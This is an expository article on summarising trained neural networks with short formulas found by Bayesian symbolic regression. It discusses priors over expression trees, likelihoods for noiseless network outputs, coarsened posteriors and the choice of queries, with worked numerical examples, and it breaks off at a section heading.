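# Summarising a trained neural network with short formulas found by Bayesian search

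## From a trained network to a formula

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the function's outputs come close to a set of examples. The trained function is fixed, but it usually has too many parts for anyone to follow. A short formula that gives nearly the same outputs can help make sense of it. A computer can search for such formulas using Bayes' rule, which probability theory uses to revise a belief when data arrive. The search starts with a preference for short formulas, shifts towards those that agree with the network, and ends with a collection of plausible formulas rather than just one. The target network is the network, or part of a network, being studied.

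### Why the weights are not an explanation

In the simplest design the input passes through a series of layers. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, gives the standard description, which for one layer comes to

output = σ(W × input + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of numbers called biases, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common σ is max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each later layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

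Anyone who has a trained network's weights can write the whole network out as an equation, and the equation for any single neuron is short. But as Wetzel points out, a network may base its output on a quantity that would fit on one line, and thousands or millions of interacting neurons can still make that quantity unrecognisable. The weights also aren't unique, since swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the table of weights but not the function.

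A closed-form formula, meaning one built from a finite number of familiar operations, offers something a person can work with. Alaa and van der Schaar, in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels* (2019), imagine a network that predicts the risk of heart disease from age x₁ and blood pressure x₂, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose its behaviour boils down to

x₁x₂(1 − x₂e^(−x₁))

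A clinician who knows nothing about neural networks can differentiate this formula with respect to blood pressure and get x₁(1 − 2x₂e^(−x₁)), which turns negative once x₂ passes e^(x₁)/2. For anyone below about 0.69 on the age scale, predicted risk therefore rises with blood pressure up to a point and then falls. The example is invented, but a doctor would want to know about this sort of oddity before relying on the network, and nobody would find it by reading the weights.

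The formula will normally be less exact than the network, and in physics at least that is part of the appeal. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) gives as the model case Newton's F = ma, which deliberately leaves out drag and relativity because the extra terms would reduce clarity more than they would improve accuracy. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) also counts surrogate models, which are fast substitutes for something slower, among the main uses of formula search. All of this assumes that the inputs mean something to the reader. Alaa and van der Schaar limit their method to models with a small or moderate number of such inputs, and a formula over ten thousand pixel values would hardly be easier to read than the network's weights.

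### Formulas as trees

To search through formulas, a computer needs a way to store and alter them. The usual one is the expression tree, with operators at the branching nodes and input variables or constants at the ends. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression*, draw cos(x₁ + x₂) like this:

```
      cos
       |
       +
      / \
    x1   x2
```

The tree is evaluated from the bottom up. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, the plus node gives 0.8 and the cosine node gives about 0.70. The tree has four nodes, and the number of nodes is the most common measure of a formula's complexity. Small edits to the tree produce neighbouring formulas. For example, replacing + with × gives cos(x₁x₂), and removing the cosine node at the top leaves x₁ + x₂.

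Ordinary regression starts from a form that a person has chosen, such as y = ax + b, and finds the best a and b. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well as the coefficients. This is much harder because the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all soon becomes impractical.

Symbolic distillation is symbolic regression in which the data are a network's own inputs and outputs. Tan and colleagues' software wraps a chosen part of a network, runs sample data through it, records the part's inputs and outputs, and passes them to a search program. The user then picks a formula and can replace the original part with it. Unlike in a laboratory, the experimenter can get an output for any input, as often as needed, and the same input gives the same output each time.

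Short formulas can replace some parts of a network better than others. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) describes a model of moving machinery with separate components for inertia, potential energy and friction. Short formulas worked well for inertia and potential energy, which are smooth, but less well for friction, which is not. A hybrid that kept the neural network only for friction was a good compromise.

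### Bayes' rule over formulas

Write f for a formula and D for the recorded inputs and outputs. Bayes' rule then reads

p(f | D) ∝ p(f) × p(D | f)

or in words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. (The constant of proportionality is the same for every formula, so it drops out of any comparison.)

The prior p(f) is the probability assigned to a formula before seeing any outputs, and it is lower for larger trees. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) observe in *Bayesian symbolic regression* that complex formulas exponentially outnumber simple ones, so leaving out the prior, which treats every formula as equally likely, puts most of the probability on complex ones.

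The likelihood p(D | f) is how probable the network's outputs would be if they were the formula's outputs plus a random error of some assumed size. A formula whose outputs are close to the network's has a high likelihood. With laboratory data the error represents measurement noise, but a network's outputs have no such noise, so here it represents whatever the formula leaves out.

Suppose formula A is short and has a prior probability 1,000 times that of formula B, but B fits better and makes the recorded outputs 50,000 times more probable. B's posterior probability is then 50 times A's. If B made the outputs only 100 times more probable, A's posterior probability would be 10 times B's. Adding queries doesn't change the ratio of the priors, but the likelihood ratio typically grows with each one.

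Guimerà and Sales-Pardo interpret the posterior as the probability that the formula f generated the data. This interpretation can't be literal for a target network, because the network generated the data. It seems better to treat the posterior as a ranking of formulas as summaries of the network, given a stated preference for short formulas and a stated tolerance for error.

Some recent work also uses the posterior's whole collection of formulas. In *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of a variable by sampling formulas for it and measuring the fraction in which each candidate cause appears. Their data are observations of the world, not network outputs, but the same fraction would show how strongly a network's behaviour indicates that its output depends on a given input.

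### Three ways for a formula to be right

Behavioural fidelity means that the formula's outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the formula's steps agree with the steps the network uses to compute its output. A formula can also be true of the world, meaning that it matches the process that produced the training data.

A toy example shows how these differ. A dial shows a lever's distance from its resting position, in either direction, but jams at 1. Someone trains a network with two hidden neurons to predict the dial reading from the lever's position x, using only positions between −1 and 1. The trained network computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). At x = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4, so the sum is correct. At x = 2, the network outputs 2, but the dial would show 1. We can now compare three formulas.

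| Formula | Network's outputs | Network's steps | The dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(x²) | match everywhere | no match | matches up to 1 |
| max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) | match everywhere | match | matches up to 1 |
| min(√(x²), 1) | match up to 1 | no match | matches everywhere |

The top two formulas agree at every input there is, so no quantity of queries can separate them. Yet the network never squares anything.

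Gaps like these occur in real networks. Tan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Vafa and co-workers, who trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) on the motion of planets. The predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression on them produced force laws that were not Newton's and that differed from one sample to the next. A formula can therefore describe a network's behaviour correctly and still be bad physics, because the network did not learn good physics.

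A formula can also be more accurate than the network it was distilled from. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained a network on a simulated universe to predict how dense the surroundings of a clump of dark matter are. They held back the densest fifth of the clumps, trained on the rest, and distilled a formula from the network. The network had the smaller average error on the training clumps (0.063 against the formula's 0.081), but on the clumps held back, its error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089. Cranmer and colleagues had refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data, however, so only its form came from the network.

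Wetzel objects to output matching because it doesn't guarantee that the formula relies on the same input features as the network. The dial example supports his objection in a simple case.

### Where the method came from

*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) made symbolic regression, already an established technique, widely known. Schmidt and Lipson filmed oscillators and pendulums, extracted their motion, and ran a genetic algorithm, which makes new formulas by recombining and mutating the better ones. For a double pendulum it found the law of energy conservation after 30 to 40 hours of computing, or 7 to 8 hours when seeded with terms from simpler systems. The search returned about ten equations, each the most accurate found at its size, and a person chose among them. Such a list is called a Pareto front, meaning that no formula the search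 found is both simpler and more accurate than one on the list. The range of the data strongly affected the result. When given only fast, chaotic motion, the search settled on conservation of angular momentum, which holds roughly at high speed, where gravity has little effect, but fails otherwise.

Schmidt and Lipson said their algorithm had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) argued in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* that the scoring rule relied on physical assumptions. *Science* had rejected their comment.

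In 2019 Alaa and van der Schaar looked for formulas that describe trained models instead of nature. They assumed only that they could query the model, and they minimised the squared difference between its output and the formula's over the whole input range. They used Meijer G-functions, a family that becomes an exponential, a logarithm or a cosine depending on its parameters, so that they could fit the formula with ordinary gradient-based optimisation instead of searching trees. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) argued that optimisation is very unlikely to find parameter values that give a readable function, and returned to searching trees, using a genetic algorithm.

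The Bayesian strand began at about the same time, with two groups that were not trying to explain neural networks. In a paper first circulated in 2019, Jin and colleagues sampled trees from a posterior and modelled the data as a weighted sum of a few small ones. In *A Bayesian machine scientist* (2020), Guimerà, Reichardt and colleagues based their prior on 4,080 formulas from Wikipedia. In one test, their program recovered the correct formula from as few as 100 noisy data points, while three rival programs failed with 400.

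In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks, which compute interactions between pairs of objects and then add them up, and found a formula for each part of the network separately. This makes the search much smaller. If each of two nested functions has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together means 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately means two billion candidates. They recovered the known force law for many of their simulated systems, but not all. The search still used a genetic algorithm.

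In March 2026, Strouwen (2026) combined the two strands in *Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics*, reporting what he describes as the first application of Bayesian symbolic regression to the missing-physics problem. A network stands in for an unknown term in a system of differential equations, and the search scores formulas against the network's outputs. The paper is an early draft with preliminary results. Genetic search remains the usual tool for distillation. In *Are you sure?*, Reuter and de Franca (2026) still consider uncertainty in symbolic regression underexplored.

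### The procedure, step by step

The dial network is small enough to take through the whole procedure by hand.

1. Query the network. Pick a distribution of inputs (the query distribution), run the network on them and record the outputs. Take 200 positions spread between −1 and 1. Had they all been positive, the bare formula x would have fitted perfectly.
2. Score each candidate by its likelihood. With negative positions included, x does badly. All three formulas in the table fit without error and tie.
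3. Penalise size through the prior. Counting nodes gives 3 for √(x²), 5 for min(√(x²), 1) and 8 for max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). A prior that depends only on size therefore puts the network's own steps last.
4. Sample from the posterior. Three formulas need no sampler, but a realistic space does. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a random walk from tree to tree, accepting or rejecting each step by a rule that makes it visit formulas in proportion to their posterior probability.
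5. Choose. The most probable formula here is √(x²). An analyst could also keep the whole sample, as a record of how much the data left open.
6. Check the choice on inputs the search never used. At x = 2, √(x²) agrees with the network and min(√(x²), 1) does not. Checking the steps means opening up the network, and finding the jam means pushing a real lever past 1.

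## The network's outputs as data, and what the error term means

Call the network g and a candidate formula f. The gap between them at input x is g(x) − f(x). For N queries, the usual likelihood treats the N gaps as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the N probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

ln p(D | f, σ) = −(N/2) ln(2πσ²) − S/(2σ²)

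where S is the sum of the squared gaps. Strouwen scores expression trees against a network's outputs with this expression. The second term is the penalty for misfit. A large σ shrinks that penalty but also lowers the first term, so assuming large errors doesn't excuse a bad formula for free.

The logarithms are natural, so differences in log-probability are measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability, and a difference of 15 nats is a factor of about 3.3 million.

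An analyst can fix σ in advance, or give it a prior and sample it along with the formula, as Strouwen does. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo instead set σ² to the value that makes the outputs most probable, which is the mean squared gap, M = S/N. Substituting that value leaves

ln p(D | f) = −(N/2) [ln(2πM) + 1]

Apart from N, the only thing that matters now is the logarithm of the mean squared gap.

### An error term without noise

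A network's outputs have no noise, so an analyst can't estimate σ by repeating a query. Reuter and de Franca distinguish randomness in the data, which more data can't remove, from the risk that the search space doesn't contain the right formula. Only this risk applies to a network, and if the search allows only short formulas, the right one is almost certainly missing.

So σ works as a tolerance, the size of gap the analyst is willing to overlook. A gap of 0.1 at a single input lowers a formula's log-likelihood by 50 nats if σ is 0.01, but by only half a nat if σ is 0.1.

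A prior on σ is therefore a judgement about acceptable error, even when it looks like a technical default. Strouwen uses an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1, which gives values of σ below 0.1 a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Data from enough queries can outweigh this prior. Still, when the true term in one of his simulations was −0.9x₁x₂, most of the sampled formulas simplified to −x₁x₂. A loose tolerance would produce this rounding, but so would a prior that penalises constants, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

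Fitting σ causes a problem when a formula matches the network's outputs exactly. All three formulas in the earlier dial example have a mean squared gap of zero on the queried range. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so their log-likelihood is infinite, and no prior could make a shorter formula that is slightly off score higher. In practice, a program needs a minimum value for σ, and choosing it still means choosing a tolerance.

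### Why the gaps are not independent

Suppose a network computes x², the queries cover 0 to 1 evenly, and the search is considering straight lines. The line with the smallest mean squared gap is x − 1/6. The network's output lies above this line until about x = 0.21, below it until about 0.79, and above it again after that. At x = 0.50 the gap is −0.0833, and at x = 0.51 it is −0.0832.

When two inputs are close together, the gap between the network's output and the formula's at one input almost determines the gap at the other, because both functions change smoothly. The Gaussian likelihood still counts the second gap as new evidence, since it multiplies the two probabilities as if the gaps were independent. Measurement noise would scatter the points randomly above and below the formula's curve, whereas misfit leaves long runs of points on the same side.

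The result is false precision. With 10,000 queries, the standard calculation gives the line a slope of 1 with a standard error of about 0.0026, but the network's own slope goes from 0 at one end of the range to 2 at the other. More queries would shrink the standard error without reducing this mismatch.

In *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, Swinburne and Perez (2024) analyse this problem for simple models that approximate computationally demanding quantum-chemistry calculations. Their setting is very close to distillation because the outputs are almost noiseless, no choice of parameters matches them all, and there are far more data points than parameters. They show that the ordinary posterior then narrows to a point, however large the misfit.

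Their fix is to keep some probability, for each data point, on parameter values that match it exactly. In the example above, the best line that agrees with the network at x = 0 is 0.75x. Its slope is nearly 100 standard errors away from 1, so the ordinary posterior gives it almost no probability, whereas theirs would keep it. The spread of the lines that remain realistically indicates how wrong any one of them may be. For models that are linear in their parameters, the method only about doubles the computation needed for fitting. It corrects the constants of a given formula but doesn't help to choose between formulas.

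That choice suffers from overconfidence too. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a model that allows only two probabilities for an event, 0.2 and 0.8, when neither is right. For a fair coin the two are equally wrong, but if it lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, which is not unusual, 0.8 comes out about a million times more probable than 0.2. With a network, chance enters through the inputs the analyst queries. Two formulas may be equally bad overall but bad in different regions, and a random sample that falls slightly more in one region can make one formula seem far more probable than the other.

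*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience where nearly all the probability went to one model, although other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

### How the number of queries sets the price of length

Now take two formulas for the same network. Formula A has a mean squared gap of 0.010. Formula B has a mean squared gap of 0.008 but a larger tree, and the prior makes it 15 nats less probable than A. If the analyst fits σ² separately for each formula, B's advantage in log-likelihood is

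(N/2) ln(0.010/0.008) = (N/2) ln 1.25 ≈ 0.112 N nats

At N = 100 that is 11.2 nats, less than the 15, so A is about 47 times more probable than B. At N = 1,000 it is 111.6 nats, and B is more probable by a factor of over 10⁴¹. B overtakes A near N = 134. Only the number of times somebody ran the network changes between these cases; the network and the two formulas stay the same.

If the analyst fixes σ² at 0.05 instead, B's advantage is N × (0.010 − 0.008)/(2 × 0.05), or 0.02 N nats, and the preference switches to B at N = 750. The switch comes later because 0.05 allows much more error than either formula makes. With σ² fixed at 0.001, it would come at N = 15.

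When σ² is fitted, lengthening a formula in a way that lowers its log prior by one nat still raises its posterior probability if the mean squared gap falls by a fraction of more than about 2/N, where N is the number of queries. That threshold is 2% with 100 queries, 0.02% with 10,000, and 0.0002% with a million. With a million queries, a longer formula can therefore be preferred for an improvement too small for a reader to notice or care about.

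The marginal likelihood averages over a formula's constants, which adds a further penalty of about ½ ln N nats for each constant. This penalty does grow with the number of queries, but only from 2.3 nats at N = 100 to 6.9 nats at N = 1,000,000, while B's advantage grows by a factor of 10,000 over the same range.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that the prior "washes out" as data accumulate, and count this as an advantage of the method. If one of the candidate formulas generated the data, the search will eventually settle on it, even with a poor prior. But a trained network rarely has an exact formula of readable length. A longer formula that follows the network's outputs slightly more closely will score better once there are enough data points, and with more data a still longer one will replace it. If the search allows the network's own operations, this can continue until it reaches the network's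 full equation, or an equivalent one, which fits perfectly but doesn't help explain the network.

So a fixed prior can't keep formulas short when queries are unlimited. The number of data points, N, measures how much somebody has observed in a laboratory, but in distillation it is closer to a setting the user chooses, and it controls the length of the formula.

### Limiting the weight of the evidence

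The simplest remedy is to fix the tolerance σ, which assumes that someone can say what size of error matters, such as half a degree in a temperature model. As the example shows, this only postpones the flip. With σ fixed, the misfit penalty is S/(2σ²), so using ten times as many queries has the same effect as dividing σ² by ten. The tolerance therefore means little unless N, the number of queries, is also given.

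Tempering raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which multiplies the log-likelihood by that power. This suits correlated gaps because the power can correct for the overlap in information. If ten neighbouring queries carry about as much information as one independent observation, the right power is 0.1. But the analyst has to supply that figure, and a fixed power again only delays the flip as N grows, here from 134 queries to about 1,340.

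Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a power that shrinks as the data accumulate. Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the recorded data exactly. Theirs conditions on the model having produced data *close* to those recorded, on the assumption that something slightly corrupted the data on the way. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which reflects how easily a sample could tell two distributions apart, and they let the permitted distance vary around an average of 1/α. The outcome is approximately the ordinary posterior with the likelihood raised to the power

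1/(1 + N/α)

The N queries then count as N/(1 + N/α) observations, which never exceeds α. Here is B's advantage in nats under three of these schemes, for comparison with its prior penalty of 15 nats.

| Queries | σ² fitted | σ² fixed at 0.05 | σ² fitted, coarsened with α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 111.6 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,115.7 | 200.0 | 11.0 |

In the last column, B never makes up its 15-nat deficit, however many queries the analyst runs. If α were above about 134, B would eventually overtake A.

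Miller and Dunson's first example tests whether a coin is fair. They allow for a corruption of about 0.02 in the share of heads, which gives α = 1,250. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the standard posterior eventually rejects fairness, while the coarsened posterior still supports it. If the coin lands heads 56% of the time, both reject it.

A second simulation is closer to distillation. The output is a slightly curved function of one input, but the model allows only straight-line effects of several correlated inputs. As the sample grows, the standard posterior includes more and more irrelevant inputs to make up for the missing curve. The coarsened posterior keeps the right number of terms even with 50,000 data points, but its range for one coefficient is much wider than necessary.

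Choosing α is harder for a network. For regression, Miller and Dunson suggest 2σ²/δ², where σ is the noise and δ is how far off they expect the model's average prediction to be. In the curved-line simulation σ was 1 and δ was 0.2, so α was 50, though they admit to "cheating" by using their knowledge of the truth. A network has no noise to put into this expression. Using the typical gap for both σ and δ gives α = 2, but an analyst who counted all the queries as two observations would learn next to nothing from them. It seems better to use α to set how much evidence the network's outputs may contribute, and to report how the summary formula changes with α. In another of Miller and Dunson's simulations, any value from 100 to 1,200 gave much the same answer.

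*Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) measures closeness with total variation distance instead of relative entropy. Total variation distance is roughly the share of the data that would have to change to make two distributions match. It could suit a formula that matches a network on most inputs but fails badly on a few. However, the method would treat those failures as contamination, and they may be what the analyst most needs to know about.

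Error bars can also come from training several networks. In *The Degeneracy Distillery*, Makinen, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) look for combinations of a scientific model's parameters that have separate effects on its data. A network learns these combinations, and symbolic regression then searches for formulas that describe them. To get error bars, they make several copies of the network and fine-tune each on a different estimate of how sensitive the data are to the parameters. At each input, the weighted mean of the copies' outputs serves as the data for the search, and the spread around that mean serves as σ.

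A gap of 0.02 between a formula and the network's output lowers the formula's log-likelihood by 2 nats where the copies of the network agree to within 0.01, but by only 0.02 nats where they differ by 0.1. A genetic algorithm searches for candidate formulas, and the final choice is based on description length, which approximates the posterior. On a test problem with a known answer, the method consistently recovered the right expressions.

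Setting the error term from the spread between separately trained copies of the network assumes that whatever the copies disagree about isn't worth describing. That is often sensible, since a quirk of one training run reveals little about the world. But the spread measures disagreement between networks, not the misfit of a short formula. If all the copies share a mistake, the error bars around it will be small, and the search will favour formulas that reproduce it. The formula also no longer describes any single network. And because each copy is a smooth function, its departures from the mean tend to be similar at neighbouring inputs, so the errors there are still not independent.

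Reuter and de Franca mention another way to let σ vary, by fitting a second function for the variance alongside the formula. For a network, this second function would show where the formula fails, which might be useful in itself.

### What the queries cover

The mean squared gap is an average over the query distribution, so the best formula depends on which inputs the analyst queries. For the network that computes x², the best line is x − 1/6 when the queries are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 2x − 2/3 when they are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and about 0.2x − 0.007 when they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2. All three are correct summaries of the same network. Concentrating the queries even more tightly around one input gives a local formula, which can be short and accurate near that input but useless elsewhere.

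Querying the network at its training inputs gives each region of the input space the weight it had in training. The resulting formula describes the network where it had examples to learn from, but may describe it poorly on rare cases. Strouwen queries his network only at the simulated experiment's measurement times. The experimental design therefore determines which inputs the search uses, and two different experiments on the same simulated bioreactor led to very different sets of formulas.

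Querying the network takes little compute, so the analyst can also evaluate it at inputs between the training examples. Makinen and colleagues draw new inputs from the same distribution as their simulation inputs. On one test problem, they drew about 2,000, compared with about 250 validation points. They report that this was the most consistent way to improve the search. The new points show the network's function in more detail, but they contain no new information about the system the network learned from. Even so, a log-likelihood summed over points gives them about eight times the total weight of the validation points.

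A regular grid gives every region equal weight, including combinations of inputs that never occur together, such as a newborn's weight with an adult's height. The formula may then use some of its limited length to fit cases that don't exist. Grids also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty values for each of five inputs make 3.2 million queries, enough data to outweigh almost any prior.

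Querying the network at inputs beyond the training range shows how it extrapolates, as x = 2 did in the dial example. These queries are needed if the aim is to predict how the network will behave in unfamiliar conditions. If the aim is to learn about the process behind the training data, it is better to leave them out, because the training data don't constrain the network at those inputs and its outputs may reflect little more than its design and random starting weights.

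### When noise hides the true formula

When a short formula did generate the data, there is a definite noise level above which it cannot be found. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the outputs of known two-variable formulas and sampled formulas from the posterior for each noisy dataset. They called the true formula learnable if no sampled formula had a shorter description length, meaning a higher posterior probability.

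With 100 data points, one formula could be learned from every dataset when the noise was low. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.6, other formulas ranked above it on some datasets, and above 2 they did so on nearly all. Above about 3, most of the sampled formulas were trivial, such as a single constant.

The arithmetic is the same as for formulas A and B. If the noise has variance s², then the true formula has a mean squared gap of about s². A constant has a gap of about s² + V, where V is the variance of the true formula's outputs over the range of the data. Suppose that the true formula contains one adjustable constant and costs Δ nats more under the prior. The two are then equally probable when

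(N/2) ln((s² + V)/s²) = Δ

For V = 1 and Δ = 15, this happens at s ≈ 1.7 with 100 points and at s ≈ 3.6 with 400. Above that level, the constant is more probable than the true formula, and no method could identify the true formula from the data alone. A third formula may become more probable than the true one at a lower s, so the calculation gives only an upper limit, but Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that it was close to the transition they observed.

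If a noiseless network has no exact short formula, the misfit of a short formula doesn't average out as random noise does, and more queries push the posterior towards longer formulas. When the data come from a true formula plus random noise, more data always help, and for any finite level of noise some N is large enough to make that formula learnable. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues leave open how well closed-form expressions can describe data that didn't come from one.

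Both cases can arise in a single project. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also trained neural networks on their noisy datasets. As the noise fell, so did the prediction error of the formula search, but the networks' error levelled off because they still had to interpolate between the data points. If someone distilled one of those networks, the formula that generated the training data would no longer fit exactly, because the network's interpolation errors would count as misfit. With few queries, the search might still select that formula because it is shorter. With enough queries, it would select a longer formula that reproduces the network's errors and therefore describes the network better but the world less accurately.

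## The prior that keeps formulas short

For a given number of queries, the prior determines how much better a longer formula must fit to outrank a shorter one. For formulas A and B above, the prior was a single figure, 15 nats. A search program needs a rule for calculating such a figure for every tree it encounters, including trees nobody has thought of.

### Growing a tree at random

Jin and colleagues use a rule for generating trees at random, and a tree's prior probability is the probability that the rule would produce it. Growth starts from a single node at depth 0. A node at depth d branches, meaning that it becomes an operator, with probability

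α(1 + d)^(−β)

A node that does not branch becomes an input variable, and growth stops there. A branching node draws its operator from a fixed list, and each of the operator's inputs becomes a new node one level down, where the same steps repeat. By default, all operators are equally likely, as are all variables, but a user can weight them.

Constants can enter a formula only through the linear transformation operator, lt(x) = ax + b. The slope a has a normal prior centred on 1 and the intercept b has one centred on 0, so the most probable lt leaves its input unchanged. Jin and colleagues also put a prior on the two variances. Strouwen uses the same rule but fixes both variances at 1.

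Strouwen sets α = 0.9 and β = 0.7, so the root branches with probability 0.9, a node at depth 1 with probability 0.554 and a node at depth 2 with probability 0.417. He uses seven operators: negation, inverse, exponential, addition, multiplication, division and lt. For a network with two inputs, the prior probabilities of x₁x₂ and lt(x₁x₂) are as follows.

| Random choice | x₁x₂ | lt(x₁x₂) |
|---|---|---|
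| Root branches | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Root draws its operator | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| Node under lt branches | none | 0.554 |
| That node draws × | none | 1/7 |
| Two nodes stop | 0.446 × 0.446 | 0.583 × 0.583 |
| They draw x₁ and x₂ | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/2 × 1/2 |
| Product | 0.0064 | 0.00086 |
| Natural logarithm | −5.05 | −7.05 |

Before anyone looks at a and b, the extra node has made the formula 7.4 times less probable.

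Much of the prior's penalty on a tree comes from the number of operators available. Each operator in a tree lowers its log prior probability by ln 7, or 1.95 nats, when there are seven to choose from. With 20 available, each would lower it by 3.0 nats, even in formulas that use none of the added operators. Adding a few operators just in case therefore strengthens the penalty on longer formulas.

Depth affects a tree's prior probability less than you might expect from the branching formula. The trees for (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ + x₂)x₁ + x₂ both have seven nodes. The second is one level deeper, but its log prior is only slightly lower, at −12.36 compared with −12.06. Trees drawn from Strouwen's prior have about 4.4 nodes on average, not counting the constants inside lt.

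In *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*, Roy, Dey and colleagues (2025) use the same branching rule with α = 0.95. They set β to 1.2 for one group of experiments and 2.0 for another, because those values gave stable results. A node at depth 1 therefore branches with probability 0.41 or 0.24, compared with Strouwen's 0.55. Roy, Dey and colleagues also prove that under this kind of prior, the probability that a tree has more than s operators falls at least exponentially in s.

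The operator weights also adjust to the data, which reduces the penalty for repeating an operator. With seven operators and the default settings, the first operator in a tree adds a penalty of 1.95 nats. Using the same operator again adds 1.39 nats, and switching to a different one adds 2.08.

### What a coefficient costs

Suppose the network computes 0.8x₁x₂. The tree lt(x₁x₂) can match it exactly with a = 0.8 and b = 0. Under Strouwen's priors, the densities at those values are 0.391 and 0.399, which lowers the log prior by 1.86, to −8.91.

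A fair comparison of the structures x₁x₂ and lt(x₁x₂) uses the marginal likelihood of lt(x₁x₂), which averages over every a and b that the prior allows. The difference between −8.91 and the −5.05 for x₁x₂ does not measure the penalty for a coefficient, because −8.91 includes a density, which is a probability per unit of a and b and so depends on their units.

Averaging lowers the score because most values of a and b fit badly. Suppose the tolerance σ is 0.5 and the queries are spread so that x₁x₂ has mean 0 and mean square 1. After 100 queries, the data constrain a and b to within about σ/√N = 0.05 of their best values, while the prior spreads them over a range about 20 times as wide. Each constant therefore reduces the average likelihood to about a twentieth of its peak, which lowers the score by 3.0 nats, or 6.0 nats for both constants.

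Fitting the coefficient gains 0.08 nats per query over plain x₁x₂. The balance looks like this, in nats.

| Queries | Gain in fit | Cost of averaging | Cost of the extra node | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 | −4.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 400 | 32.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 | +22.6 |

At 25 queries, x₁x₂ is about 100 times more probable, even though its error is a quarter of the true value everywhere. The two structures become equally probable at about 100 queries. A coefficient closer to 1 takes more queries to detect, and for 0.95x₁x₂ the crossover comes at about 2,200.

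A program that samples a and b along with the tree gets the same result without computing this average explicitly, because the share of samples with a given structure reflects that structure's probability summed over all its constants.

Several things favour formulas without coefficients. A coefficient requires an extra node. It also adds an intercept, even when the formula doesn't need one, and here the unused intercept accounts for half of the averaging penalty. An operator that only multiplied by a constant would lower the crossover to about 60 queries. The crossover also depends on the tolerance, and with σ = 0.1 it would come at four queries.

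Guimerà and colleagues found something similar with a different prior. They tried to recover the three equations of the Rössler system, a standard example of a chaotic system, from noisy measurements. At the higher noise level, the most probable formulas for two of the equations left out terms that were small because they were multiplied by 0.2, and the resulting formulas were almost indistinguishable from the true equations.

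Jin and colleagues' original model avoids most of the problem because it fits the weights in its sum of trees by ordinary least squares, outside the trees. In that model, 0.8x₁x₂ is the tree x₁x₂ with a weight of 0.8, and the weight does not lower the tree's prior probability. Strouwen uses the same prior on trees but compares a single tree directly with the network's output, so the 0.8 has to come from an lt node. Roy and colleagues object that least squares treats the weights as known exactly. They keep the weighted sum but give the weights a prior and average over them.

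Normal priors centred near 1 and 0 also assume that the data are scaled to give coefficients near those values. If a change of units turned the coefficient 0.8 into 800, it would lie 799 standard deviations from the centre of Strouwen's prior, and its log prior density would fall by about 319,000 nats. An analyst should therefore rescale the network's inputs and outputs before using this prior.

### One function, many trees

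The tree-growing rule assigns probabilities to trees, but the reader of a summary cares about functions. The trees x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ represent the same function, so its prior probability is 0.0128, twice the figure in the table. A scaled product has six trees, because lt can go around the whole product or either factor, and each version can be written in two orders. Their probabilities add up to 0.0044. The plain product is therefore only 2.9 times as probable as the scaled one, rather than the 7.4 times found by comparing single trees.

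The same formula can also be written with operations that cancel, such as taking an inverse twice. In one of Strouwen's examples, eight of the ten sampled formulas for a term were −x₁x₂, written in four different ways.

Guimerà and colleagues remove such duplicates. Their program uses computer algebra to reduce each new tree to a standard form, and if an earlier tree had the same form, it gives the new one zero probability. Roy and colleagues keep the duplicates, partly because checking for equivalence takes a lot of computation and never catches every case, and partly because a sampler may need to pass through them to reach other formulas. As a result, functions that can be written in many ways get extra prior probability for reasons unrelated to the network.

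### Learning the prior from existing formulas

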